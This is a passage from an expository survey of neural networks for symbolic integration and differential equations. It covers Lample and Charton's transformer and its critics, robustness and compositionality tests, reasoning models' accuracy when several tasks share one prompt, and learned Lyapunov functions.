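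The main objection is that all 500 test problems came from the backward generator. Differentiation makes nested functions grow quickly. In Davis's example, sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), the derivative is a product of four cosines, three of which have sines nested inside them, so a function of 5 symbols in prefix order becomes a problem of 17. The comparison therefore showed that the network is very good at finding a short integral for a very long expression when one exists. Davis thought it understandable that Mathematica's developers had not given such problems much priority.

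The crossed tests, which Davis cited, support this objection by showing that skill on backward problems is a poor guide to skill on forward ones. The network trained on all three kinds could do both, so the objection weakens the comparison with Mathematica more than it weakens the method. Lample and Charton left forward problems out of that comparison because a computer algebra system had already solved all of them. The by-parts problems were not screened this way and would have made a useful second test, but the paper gives no Mathematica score for them.

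Later evidence suggests that backward problems are unusual. Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, built a test suite partly from users' requests and bug reports. Barket and colleagues found 8,174 problems in it where both the function and its integral are elementary. The functions had 2.6 operands on average and the integrals 6.5, so the answers were typically longer than the problems. The suite probably favours integrals that Maple can already do, but it is closer to what people ask of such software than problems made by differentiating random functions.

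Another objection was that the network never had to simplify a problem before solving it. Davis's example was

∫ (sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ))) dx

The function looks complicated but always equals 1, because sin² + cos² = 1 for any angle, so the integral is x + C. The backward and by-parts generators cannot produce such a problem, and the forward one would do so only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. Charton acknowledged to Davis that the system did no simplification at this stage and could not have solved problems like this one. Davis did not consider this a serious flaw in the general method. Lample and Charton could run a simplifier first, or train the network on expressions that a program had deliberately complicated, but either fix would make the network more dependent on the software it was supposed to outperform.

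The training data also contained no variable other than x, according to the paper's list of symbols. Davis thought it unknown whether the network could integrate t with respect to t, and "essentially certain" that it could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), a standard exercise with the answer (1/a)·arctan(x/a). On problems like these, in Davis's view, it fell far short of a high-school calculus student. Davis described the network's range slightly too narrowly, however, by allowing only constants from −5 to 5. The generators started from those numbers, but simplifying and differentiating produce larger ones, such as the 14 in the arcsine example.

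Roger Germundsson, head of research and development at Wolfram, which makes Mathematica, made a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks* (2020). He said the training data covered only "a thin slice of possible expressions", with one variable and no special functions such as the error function, which comes from integrating the bell curve. The Facebook group replied that very simple modifications would let the method handle special functions. Germundsson also objected that the test used only two of Mathematica's commands, one for integrals and one for differential equations, though its users have hundreds of other tools.

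Davis's last major objection was that the network always gives an answer. Every test problem had an elementary integral, but most complicated functions have none. A slight change to a backward problem would almost certainly produce a function with no elementary integral, and the network would still write one down, which would have to be wrong. Mathematica would stop without an answer or run out of time. Davis argued that anyone who considers a wrong answer worse than none would rank Mathematica far ahead on a test set of random, very complex functions.

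This criticism is fair to the network by itself, but it has less force if the network is paired with a checker. The checker could reject every candidate whose derivative doesn't match the problem, and return nothing if none pass. Lample and Charton used such a checker to mark the network's answers, and they acknowledged that the assurance of correctness came from outside the model. Davis replied that the check can itself be hard, because it means deciding whether two very complicated expressions are equal.

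The paper did not test two of Davis's other suspicions. A program that differentiates f(g(h(x))) probably writes the three resulting factors in the same order every time, so the network might have learned to rely on that order and fail on the other five. The test data also did not include sums that combine a typical forward problem with a typical backward one. Davis compared the network to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", one who has not learned the rules but has developed a feeling for what integrals look like. Scores on a familiar kind of problem cannot show whether this is right, since a network with only a good feeling for integrals would also score well.

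### Near-duplicates in the test sets

After finding renamed duplicates in their own polynomial data, Piotrowski and colleagues looked for similar overlap in the integration data. They replaced every constant with the same placeholder, ignored plus and minus signs in front of numbers, and counted how many test problems then matched one in the training set. This treats 30cos(39x) and 17cos(83x) as the same problem. They found matches for 25% of the backward test problems, 65% of the forward and 76% of the by-parts.

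Barket and colleagues described this as a possible case of data leakage, where the training data contains information about the test answers. It is a mild case, because the matching problems have different coefficients, which the network still has to work out. The matches also cannot explain most of the success. Even if every error on the backward test fell among the 75% of problems with no match, the network would still have solved about 99.6% of them. The same calculation gives about 98% for by-parts problems and about 89% for forward ones. These figures are rough because Piotrowski and colleagues counted matches in test sets of roughly 7,800 to 10,000 problems, while Lample and Charton scored 5,000 from each generator. The placeholder also accounts only for changed numbers, so two problems that differ by a single function would still count as unrelated.

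Barket and colleagues proposed a generator that avoids both the overlap and the bias in length. It runs the reasoning of the Risch algorithm, the general procedure for integration, in reverse. The function 1/(log(x) + 1) has no elementary integral, whereas 1/(x(log(x) + 1)) integrates to log(log(x) + 1). The generator fixes a denominator such as log(x) + 1, leaves the numerator unknown, and works out which numerators guarantee an elementary integral. For this denominator, the numerator can be any constant divided by x.

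In a sample of 10,000 pairs from the new generator, the problem and its answer differed in length by fewer than ten symbols 86% of the time, compared with 65% for by-parts pairs, 29% for forward pairs and 9% for backward pairs. After Barket and colleagues replaced the constants with a placeholder, 97% of the new pairs were still unique. This figure is not directly comparable with the overlap in Lample and Charton's data, because 10,000 pairs have far fewer chances to coincide than tens of millions do. The generator covers logarithms and exponentials but leaves out roots. Barket and colleagues did not train a network on its output to see whether the extra variety helps.

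### A different test set, and networks that began with language

The lead over Mathematica depended heavily on the choice of problems. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, built a smaller, simpler collection of problems. They multiplied up to five functions from a short list (x, a constant, sine, cosine, tangent, logarithm, exponential, square root and cube root) and differentiated each product, which gave 12,122 pairs. Mathematica scored 98.30% on the 2,425 pairs they kept for testing.

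Mathematica had up to 12 hours per problem, but the extra time probably doesn't explain the rise from 84.0%, since by Lample and Charton's timings, more time could have raised its score on their test to at most 86.2%. The score rose because these problems were ones that Mathematica could solve.

Kubota and colleagues trained eight networks that differed in design and in formula notation. The best, a recurrent network, scored 98.80%, ahead of Mathematica by about 12 problems. A transformer using Lample and Charton's notation scored 97.48%, slightly behind Mathematica. Counting a problem as solved if any of the eight networks got it right raised the score to 99.79%, because the networks tended to fail on different problems. Like the fifty-candidate scores, this figure depends on a checker to pick out the right answer.

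Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, tested whether a network already trained on human language would need fewer examples. They took a transformer that could translate English into Romanian and trained it further on one million pairs from a single generator, whereas Lample and Charton had used 20 to 40 million. For comparison, they trained a network of the same size from scratch on the same pairs. Each network gave one answer per problem.

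| Trained on | Tested on | From scratch | Pretrained on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Forward | 79.4% | 87.4% |
| Backward | Backward | 83.4% | 92.2% |
| By parts | By parts | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Forward | Backward | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Backward | Forward | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| By parts | Backward | 20.5% | 35.0% |

Pretraining on translation helped on forward and backward problems from the generator used in training, but made much less difference on problems from another generator. Noorbakhsh and colleagues concluded that their network generalised better. Its scores on problems from another generator were higher, but apart from the last row, the gains were small and the scores stayed very low.

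The choice of language pair made little difference. Nine smaller networks, which had started with different pairs such as English to Greek or French to English, were each trained on 100,000 examples. No pair was best on every kind of problem. On backward problems, each network scored between 67.8% and 71.4%, and 83.5% of the problems were solved by at least one of the nine.

They also tested the larger networks on problems consisting mostly of one type of function, and both did worst on polynomials. The pretrained network that had learned from forward data solved 91.9% of the mostly trigonometric problems but only 60.6% of the mostly polynomial ones. A student would find the polynomials easier, because integrating them takes a single rule, which turns xⁿ into xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). Noorbakhsh and colleagues suggested that polynomials are harder to compress into short expressions. Arithmetic may also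 be a cause, as it was for the networks that simplified polynomials, since every term needs an exact coefficient.

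## Small changes, sums and longer integrals

Lample and Charton's network solved nearly all new problems from the generators that had produced its training data. Welleck and colleagues took the published version, trained on data from all three generators, and tested it on slightly different problems. They changed the numbers in problems it could solve, added together problems it had solved, and made the expressions longer and the numbers larger. The rules of integration stay the same under all these changes.

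### How the tests count a failure

Beam search returns the network's N most probable answers to a problem. Welleck and colleagues counted the problem as a failure if none of those answers had the original function as its derivative. The failure rate, Fail@N, is the share of problems that fail. For example, if the first answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, and a right answer appears lower in the top ten on another 20, Fail@1 is 30% and Fail@10 is 10%.

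SymPy checked the answers. When it ran out of time, answers were nearly always counted as correct, so the failure rates are if anything too low. The tests left out hyperbolic functions, which SymPy simplifies poorly.

### The same function with other numbers

The first test used seven basic functions, each with 1,000 pairs of coefficients k and m of up to 100. None of these numbers was unusual, since 99.4% of the positive integers in the sample of training data lay between 1 and 100.

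| Function | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k·ln(mx) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| kx | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k·x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| k·exp(mx) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| k·sin(mx) | 29.7% | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| k·cos(mx) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| k·tan(mx) | 24.2% | 17.4% | 13.9% |

The integral of k·ln(mx) is kx(ln(mx) − 1), so the network only has to copy the two coefficients into a fixed template. For kx it has to halve k. The other five integrals need a fraction such as k/m or k/43, and the network was unreliable on these. It integrated 26x⁴² correctly as (26/43)x⁴³, but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴². For 53x⁴² its answer simplified to x⁴³ + 1, whose derivative is 43x⁴².

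Welleck and colleagues concluded that the network had not fully learned to divide coefficients, but their examples suggest that division is only part of the difficulty. The network solved 30cos(39x), which requires reducing 30/39 to 10/13, but failed on 17cos(83x), which only requires copying the two numbers into place because they have no common factor. The coefficients always appear in the same positions in the integral of a logarithm, but the written form of a cosine's integral depends on whether anything cancels, so each problem requires working out whether to copy the numbers or simplify them.

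The network showed the same weakness on harder problems. The researchers took functions it had integrated correctly from Lample and Charton's validation set, which was held back from training, and made one small change to each. Multiplying the function by a whole number of up to 100 made the network's first answer wrong 16.3% of the time, and dividing it by such a number made it wrong 13.7% of the time. Adding a term caused fewer failures, 3.3% for eˣ and 5.3% for ln(x).

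If the arithmetic of coefficients causes most of these failures, they should largely disappear when something else does the arithmetic. Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024), in *AlphaIntegrator*, trained a small transformer to choose each step of an integration, such as a substitution, and left a symbolic program to carry it out. Their system failed on 0.0% of the cosine problems, 0.2% of the sine problems and 0.4% of those with x⁴². They compare these rates with the older network's published Fail@10 rates, which are around 20% for sine and cosine. The comparison is loose, because their coefficients stopped at 50 and their search kept five candidates at each step, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by the set-up. Their system still failed on 14.1% of the k·tan(mx) problems, so arithmetic cannot explain all the failures.

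### Adding up integrals that the network had solved

To test compositionality, Welleck and colleagues collected functions that the network had integrated correctly and added two, three or four of them. They drew 1,000 sums for each combination. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the network needed no new technique. The rates below are for its first answer.

| Parts of the sum | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
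|---|---|---|---|
| Basic functions with coefficients | 29.2% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Powers, such as x²⁰⁹ | 84.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Validation problems | 15.0% | 43.6% | 79.2% |

The network integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but for their sum it gave x²⁰⁵/205, which omits one term and has the wrong exponent in the other. Checking fifty candidate answers instead of one lowered the failure rate on sums of two powers only to 70.8%.

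Chance errors on the parts cannot explain these failures. Beam search always returns the same answers for the same problem, so the failure rate on each part by itself was exactly zero. If the network had integrated the terms one by one, it would have got the sums right too.

But the rate for powers probably overstates the problem. The exponents ran up to 1,000, and numbers above 100 were rare in training, so these sums test unfamiliar numbers as well as the sum rule. The other two rows are better evidence because their coefficients were of ordinary size and the validation problems were short enough that their sums were no longer than those in training.

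### Longer expressions and larger numbers

The training expressions contained at most 15 operators. For the extrapolation test, Welleck and colleagues generated problems in the same way but with a higher limit. The network's first answer was wrong on 1.6% of problems within the training range, 10.7% at 20 operators, 17.2% at 25, 37.1% at 30 and 59.2% at 35. With ten candidates, the error rate at 35 operators was still 49.0%. The network still solved some problems beyond its training range, but its accuracy fell gradually as the number of operators grew.

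Numbers above 100 were rare in the training data. Integers between 100 and 200 made up 0.2% of the positive integers in the sample. When the coefficients of the basic functions were well above 100, the network still handled some of them, but its failure rate on others rose to nearly 100%.

### A program that looks for failures

The tests so far cover only the changes the researchers thought of. To find others, they wrote SAGGA, a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeatedly altering them and keeping the best. SAGGA works on expression trees, so every altered problem is still a valid formula.

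The search starts from a few seed problems, by default 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1. It makes about 1,000 altered copies by changing parts of their trees, such as replacing one number with another or x with 3x². The network tries to solve each one. A problem scores zero if the network's first answer is right. Otherwise, shorter problems score higher, because short failures are easier to understand. The search stores the high scorers in an archive, sorts them into ten groups of similar problems and takes the best of each group as seeds for the next round. The grouping keeps the search from producing many versions of one failure. The search stops once the archive holds 1,000 problems, which took three rounds of about four minutes each with the default settings.

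Welleck and colleagues could direct the search by changing the scoring and the permitted alterations. When the search could alter only the numbers, it found failures on some of the simplest integrals. The network correctly integrated −103 as −103x, but for −104 it wrote x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625. It also integrated 2x⁴² + 21 correctly and 2x⁴² + 22 incorrectly. They suspected that the long, unsimplified form of the network's answers made it hard for the network to follow a rule as short as "multiply the constant by x".

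When the search could choose its alterations freely, it also found problems whose answers need functions outside the network's vocabulary. The integral of 169sin(4x)/x needs a special function called the sine integral, which the training data did not include, but the network still wrote an elementary formula. This supports Davis's objection that the network always gives an answer. For the integral of 1/(x⁴⁸(3x + 2)⁴⁹), it wrote an endless string of digits.

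A search like this shows that failures are easy to find and what they look like, but it cannot show how common they are, because it keeps only the problems the network gets wrong.

### Whether a better search would help

Beam search builds answers one symbol at a time and keeps only the most probable partial answers at each step. It can therefore discard the start of the right answer even if the network gives the complete answer the highest probability. Welleck and colleagues called this a search error. In a model error, the network gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so even a perfect search for the most probable answer would not find the right one.

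They tested for this on the forward problems in the validation set. For each problem the network got wrong, they compared the probability it assigned to the known correct integral with the probability it assigned to its own answer. The correct integral was less probable in 91.6% of cases, so even a search that always found the most probable answer would not have fixed those failures. When none of ten candidates was correct, the known integral was less probable than all ten in 65.2% of cases.

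This rules out beam search as the main cause of the wrong first answers on these problems. The figure may be somewhat high, since an integral has many correct written forms and the comparison used only one of them. It also covers only ordinary problems, without the sums and long expressions that caused the most trouble. A separate check on the basic functions supports the same conclusion. When none of the 500 candidates was correct, the network had given its top candidate an average probability of 0.94, and the 500 together accounted for more than 99% of the total probability.

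A cruder remedy is to ignore the network's ranking and check many more answers. On k·exp(mx), checking 500 candidates instead of one cut failures from about 30% to about 3%. For harder problems, the checking time rises quickly. SymPy took about five minutes to check one candidate for each of 3,000 sums of powers, and more than two hours to check fifty for each.

### Several integrals in one prompt

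The network in these tests wrote its answer without working through any steps first. Today's general language models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and they solve a single simple integral almost perfectly. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that can solve a task alone can still solve it when the prompt also contains other tasks.

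They used eight sets of tasks, mostly established benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. One set was their own collection of 1,000 integrals, with 200 from each of five classes:

- powers of x
- exponentials
- sines, cosines and tangents
- logarithms and simple fractions
- products that need integration by parts

The numbers were small, with the multiplier in front between −5 and 5 and the exponents and inner coefficients between −15 and 15. A program checked each answer by differentiating it.

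Seven models with freely downloadable weights attempted the integrals, first one at a time and then in groups. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba. The other three, whose names begin with R1 in the table, were smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and trained on reasoning it had written. The table compares prompts containing one integral with prompts containing six. The last two columns give the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes) per integral.

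| Model | Correct, alone | Correct, six together | Tokens, alone | Tokens, six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 99.9% | 99.2% | 1,914 | 1,029 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.7% | 98.8% | 2,887 | 946 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 2,321 | 670 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 724 | 564 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 96.4% | 90.8% | 2,519 | 547 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 93.7% | 86.7% | 2,462 | 613 |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | 98.5% | 96.7% | 4,082 | 1,339 |

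Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on average, from 98.3%, compared with a fall of 10.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Li and colleagues also ran the test using only tasks that a model had solved three times out of three when given alone. Accuracy still fell on the integrals and on every other set except two that need little reasoning, so the fall was not just due to unreliable models having more chances to make mistakes. Claude Opus 5, a large commercial model from Anthropic, was not tested on the integrals, but it lost about 7 points on the science questions with ten to a prompt.

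### Implicit budgeting

Li and colleagues explain the losses by what they call an implicit thinking budget. Nobody told the models to be brief, and even with 20 integrals in a prompt no response ran into the length limit, yet the models wrote less about each task as the number of tasks grew. The reduction roughly followed a power law. With n tasks in the prompt, the reasoning per task shrank to about

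n^(−0.54)

of its length when the task was alone, taking the median over models and sets of tasks. That is 38% of the original length for six tasks and 20% for twenty. The exponent varied widely, from −0.04 to −0.88.

Long and short tasks lost about the same proportion of their reasoning. That loss matters little for a task that needs little reasoning, but it leaves too little for one that needs a long derivation. Tasks with long reasoning were affected most, and for a given model the same tasks tended to fail whatever the size of the group.

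The strongest evidence that shorter reasoning causes the errors comes from an experiment in which researchers gave a model one task at a time, but cut off its reasoning at about the length it had used for that task in a group. Accuracy again fell most on the tasks with long reasoning. It fell further than it had in the groups, presumably because a sudden cut does more harm than the model shortening its own reasoning.

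The integrals fit this account only loosely. Qwen3 14B shortened its reasoning by 71% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen3.8 27B shortened its reasoning by 22% and lost 1.0. How much a model shortens its reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses, at least when comparing models on problems this easy. Training seems to matter as well. When Li and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3 7B on the science questions, all three shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the final stage lost much less accuracy.

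It is also unclear whether the models are dividing their reasoning between tasks. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long stretch of Shakespeare in front of a single olympiad problem. Qwen3.5-27B then wrote 43% less reasoning, and its accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 67.8%, although it had only one task. In another Qwen model, which they examined more closely, most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, where a model would normally double-check. Extra material in the prompt may simply make models stop sooner.

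The number of tasks seems to have its own effect. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models up to 2,000 easy items at once, such as short sums to solve and total, and found that the number of items contributed more to the decline in performance than the length of the text did. Some of that decline is ordinary accumulation of errors, because one wrong answer makes the total wrong.

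Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite diagnosis in an earlier study, *REST*. They tested 34 models on several problems at once and blamed overthinking, meaning needlessly long reasoning on simple problems. Their results agree with the newer ones on which problems suffer. DeepSeek-R1 lost almost nothing on grade-school word problems but 29 points on the 2024 AIME exam. Li and colleagues compared the length of the reasoning on each task in a group with its length when the task was alone, and their comparison favours the view that grouped tasks get too little reasoning.

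When the limit is explicit, models divide their tokens among problems unevenly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of competition problems with one stated token limit for the whole set. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given, largely regardless of how many points each was worth. With 20 problems, the five models the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on only about eight.

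### Two different weaknesses

The 2021 and 2026 studies of integrals both put several solved integrals together and found more errors, but they tested different skills. In the 2026 study, Li and colleagues also printed each group as one integral of a long sum, but their prompt then listed the terms, asked for a separate answer to each, and told the model not to add the answers together. The model never had to apply the sum rule or write a combined integral, which is what the 2019 network failed to do.

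The causes also differ. The 2019 network translated one sequence of symbols directly into another, without intermediate reasoning. Adding a term changed the sequence enough to make the network fail on problems it had solved before, which raises the question of whether it had learned a rule that covers sums. The newer models mostly apply the right rule to each term but lose accuracy when they reason less about it, so their weakness is in how they divide their effort among the terms.

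The scores are not directly comparable either, because Welleck and colleagues counted a whole sum as wrong if any part was wrong, while Li and colleagues marked each integral separately. If errors within a prompt are independent, 95.8% accuracy per integral roughly means that 23% of prompts with six integrals would contain at least one error. That figure would be about 10% if the models did as well as they do on single integrals. For Qwen3.8 27B, the two figures are about 7% and 1%. The 2019 network's first answer was wrong on 60% of sums of only four basic functions.

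## Differential equations

Integration problems are the simplest differential equations. Solving the others usually involves an integral too, with a few other steps before and after it.

### From an integral to an equation

Take the equation xy′ − y + x = 0, for positive x. The solver first has to recognise its type, because each type has its own method. This one is linear, since y and y′ appear only to the first power and never multiply each other. The usual method for linear equations is to rearrange until one side is the derivative of something simple. Here, dividing by x² and moving the last term across gives

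(xy′ − y)/x² = −1/x

By the quotient rule, the left side is the derivative of y/x. Integrating both sides gives y/x = C − log(x), so y = Cx − x·log(x).

The constant of integration needs more care here than in an integration problem, where the solver can add it at the end. Here it appears halfway through, and the last step multiplies it by x. A solver who added it only at the end would write y = −x·log(x) + C, which satisfies the equation only when C is zero. A second-order equation has two such constants.

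The same family of solutions can also be written in many ways. For example, setting C = log(c) turns the answer into y = x·log(c/x). A marker has to substitute the model's answer into the equation, because subtracting a reference answer from it may not give zero if the two use different constants.

### Building an equation from its solution

Lample and Charton also trained their transformer on differential equations, and again made each problem from its answer. Suppose the answer is to be y = x·log(c/x). The first step is to solve for c. Dividing by x gives y/x = log(c/x), and taking exponentials gives

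c = x·e^(y/x)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to x, remembering that y depends on x. The left side is constant, so its derivative is zero:

0 = e^(y/x)·(1 + y′ − y/x)

An exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be zero. Multiplying it by x gives xy′ − y + x = 0, which no longer contains c. As a check, differentiating the starting function gives y′ = log(c/x) − 1, so xy′ = x·log(c/x) − x = y − x, and the equation holds for every c.

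The method works for any function that can be solved for c. Lample and Charton ensured that c could be solved for by placing it in only one spot in a random function, which rules out cases like c·log(x + c). For second-order equations, they used two constants and eliminated them one at a time. For example, y = c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ gives y″ − y = 0. The second elimination worked only about half the time, and they skipped the functions where it failed.

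Lample and Charton made 40 million first-order and 40 million second-order training equations. The first-order equations averaged 124 symbols and their solutions 23, while the second-order equations averaged 149 and their solutions 24. As with the backward integrals, the problems were much longer than their solutions.

### Scores and the comparison with Mathematica

On 5,000 new first-order equations, the network's first answer was right 77.6% of the time, and at least one of its fifty most probable answers was right 94.0% of the time. For second-order equations, the figures were 43.0% and 81.2%. On integrals, considering fifty answers instead of one had raised accuracy by only a few percentage points.

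Lample and Charton attribute the difference to the number of equivalent solutions. For one first-order equation, all ten of the network's top answers were correct, though they looked different. Two of them were

9√x / (√(c + 2x)·√log(x)) and 9 / (√(c/x + 2)·√log(x))

If the network divides its probability among many correct forms, a single wrong answer can rank above each of them. This would explain why a right answer often appeared further down the list, but not why all fifty answers were wrong for almost a fifth of the second-order equations.

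They compared the network with Mathematica on 500 equations of each order, allowing Mathematica 30 seconds per equation.

| Solver | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Network, one answer | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Network, 10 candidates | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| Network, 50 candidates | 97.0% | 81.0% |

When limited to one answer per equation, the network was slightly ahead on first-order equations and far behind on second-order ones. It had a clear lead only when a checker could test up to fifty candidate answers per equation.

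Davis objected that the two systems were searching different sets of possible solutions. Many differential equations have solutions that only special functions can express. For example, solving x²y″ + xy′ + (x² − 16)y = 0 requires Bessel functions. Mathematica has to consider such functions, while the network was limited to elementary ones, and every test equation had an elementary solution. Davis called this an "entirely unfair advantage" for the network. The advantage is greater than for integrals because many of the special functions that solve differential equations take two inputs, which multiplies the number of possible formulas.

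Nobody measured how much this lowered Mathematica's score. The scoring may have lowered it further, since Lample and Charton grouped answers that contained special functions or unfinished integrals with failures to find a solution. As with integrals, the comparison does not show that the network is the better general solver.

Most differential equations have no elementary solution. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations*, Panju and Ghodsi (2021) proposed a method that needs no solved examples. It adjusts a formula step by step to reduce the error in the equation at thousands of points, and returns the best formula it reaches. The result is often an approximation, and they report that the method fails to solve many equations that Lample and Charton's network solves exactly.

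### Predicting stability without solving

Engineers often need to know how a system behaves more than they need a formula for it. Several quantities that change together, such as the position and speed of a satellite, form a system of differential equations. An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes, and it is locally stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. One small example is

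x′ = sin(y) − 2x

y′ = x² − y

The system has an equilibrium at x = y = 0. Near that point, sin(y) is almost y and x² is too small to matter, so the system behaves like x′ = y − 2x and y′ = −y. The standard test puts the coefficients in a matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (0, −1) and computes its eigenvalues, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The eigenvalues are −2 and −1, both negative, so the equilibrium is stable. Changing −y to +y in the second equation makes one eigenvalue +1 and the equilibrium unstable.

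In *Learning advanced mathematical computations from examples*, Charton, Hayat and Lample (2020) trained transformers to predict properties of differential systems directly from the equations. They used more than 50 million random examples for each task and gave the networks no mathematical rules. One task was to predict controllability, which means that adjusting certain inputs, such as the thrust of an engine, can steer a system to any nearby state. Another was to predict whether a partial differential equation, in which the unknown function depends on several variables such as time and position, has a solution and whether that solution dies away over time.

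For comparison, they trained fastText, a simple text classifier that looks only at which symbols and short strings of symbols occur.

| Task | Transformer | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (half the systems stable) | 96.4% | 60.6% |
| Controllability (half controllable) | 97.4% | 70.5% |
| Controllability when the equations change with time (83% controllable) | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| Existence and fading of solutions to partial differential equations | 98.4% | not tested |

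The transformers were less accurate when they had to produce numbers. When a larger network predicted how fast a system returns to equilibrium, it came within 10% of the correct speed in 86.6% of cases. Charton and colleagues also asked for a feedback matrix, which sets a system's inputs from its current state to keep it stable. Only 15.8% of the network's matrices came within 10% of the reference matrix, but 66.5% stabilised the system. Many different matrices can stabilise a system, so comparing answers with a single reference would have marked most of the working ones as wrong.

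The network also had to predict stability for systems unlike those in training. It was trained on systems of two to five equations, and it scored 78.7% on systems of six and 89.5% on systems with longer expressions. Both results are well above guessing but well below its 96.4% on systems like those in training.

Charton and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the networks were exploiting a flaw in the generator, because fastText would have found any trivial solution. This check is weak because fastText can't detect anything that depends on how the parts of a formula fit together. They concluded that the networks had most probably learned shortcuts. Tasks with more steps were no harder for the networks, and adding the intermediate results that a person would use to the training examples did not improve accuracy. Both findings suggest that the networks were not computing eigenvalues in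 the textbook way. Shortcuts are also easier to use on a yes-or-no question than on one that asks for a formula, and a yes-or-no answer can't be checked by substitution.

### Lyapunov functions

The eigenvalue test only covers small disturbances. For larger ones, mathematicians look for a Lyapunov function, an idea Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. It works like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. The function V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system is stable.

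For the system x′ = −x, y′ = −y, the function V = x² + y² is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = −2x² − 2y², which is never positive. No general method exists for finding Lyapunov functions. Software can search for them in small polynomial systems, but it becomes very slow as the systems grow.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, made training data by starting from V. The obvious way is to let the system move straight downhill on V, but then finding V is just an integration problem. They therefore slowed or sped up the downhill motion by random amounts and added a random sideways motion that leaves V unchanged. With V = x² + y², the downhill motion is (−2x, −2y), and (−3y, 3x) is a sideways motion. Adding them gives

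x′ = −2x − 3y

y′ = 3x − 2y

The rate of change of V is 2x(−2x − 3y) + 2y(3x − 2y). The xy terms cancel and leave −4x² − 4y², so V still works, although this is harder to see from the equations.

A transformer trained on a million polynomial systems of this kind solved 99% of new ones with a single answer. With fifty candidates, it solved 73% of random stable systems that ordinary software had solved. It depended much less on how its problems were made than Lample and Charton's backward-trained network, which had done far worse on forward integrals. Adding 300 examples of a related, easier problem to the training set raised the 73% score to 83%.

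Alfarano and colleagues also tried systems whose stability was unknown. Among random polynomial systems of two to five equations, their best network found a valid Lyapunov function for 10.1%, against 2.1% for the best existing tool. For non-polynomial systems of two or three equations, another of their networks succeeded on 12.7%, against 3.5%. These figures understate the networks' ability, because most random systems are unstable and so have no Lyapunov function. The functions the networks found are new results, and a separate program checked them.

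For comparison with the networks, 25 master's students each had 30 minutes to work on three polynomial systems. The students solved 7 of the 75 problems (9.33%), while the network trained on the enriched data scored 84% on the set the problems came from. Ten minutes is very little time for a problem like this, so the comparison measures speed as much as skill.

General language models can also help with this search. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) asks a language model only for the form of the function, such as which terms it should contain, and uses an optimisation program to find the coefficients. The system outperformed every other method the paper tested, including ones based on neural networks and on the older polynomial software. AlphaIntegrator divided the work on integrals in a similar way.

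### Approximate solutions

When an equation has no exact solution, applied mathematicians often look for a formula that becomes accurate as some quantity gets very small or very large. *HARDMath* (2024) collected 1,466 problems of this kind, inspired by a graduate course, and the models of the time did poorly on them. *HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 211 harder problems that students in such a course at Harvard wrote or adapted from textbooks.

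One of the larger groups consists of boundary-layer problems. In this example, ε is a very small number:

εy″ − xy′ + x³y = 0, with y(0) = A and y(1) = B

The solver first drops the term with ε, which leaves y′ = x²y. Its solution is y = A·e^(x³/3), with the constant chosen to make y(0) = A. At x = 1 this gives about 1.4A, which is usually not B, and there is no second constant left to adjust. The true solution therefore has to bend sharply near x = 1, where y″ becomes so large that the dropped term matters again. In that thin layer the equation is close to εy″ = y′, which allows an extra term proportional to e^(−(1−x)/ε). Choosing its size to close the gap gives

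y ≈ A·e^(x³/3) + (B − A·e^(1/3))·e^(−(1−x)/ε)

With A = 1, B = 2 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.60 at x = 1 and only 0.004 at x = 0.95. The solver has to work out which term to drop, where the layer lies and how wide it is, because none of this is explicit in the equation.

Each week, the students had to write a problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could not solve. To mark an answer, a program put random values between 1 and 2 into the model's formula and the students' formula and compared the results. The scores below are for one attempt per problem by models from mid-2025 or earlier.

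| Model | All problems | Boundary layers | Nonlinear partial differential equations | Integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 23.1% |
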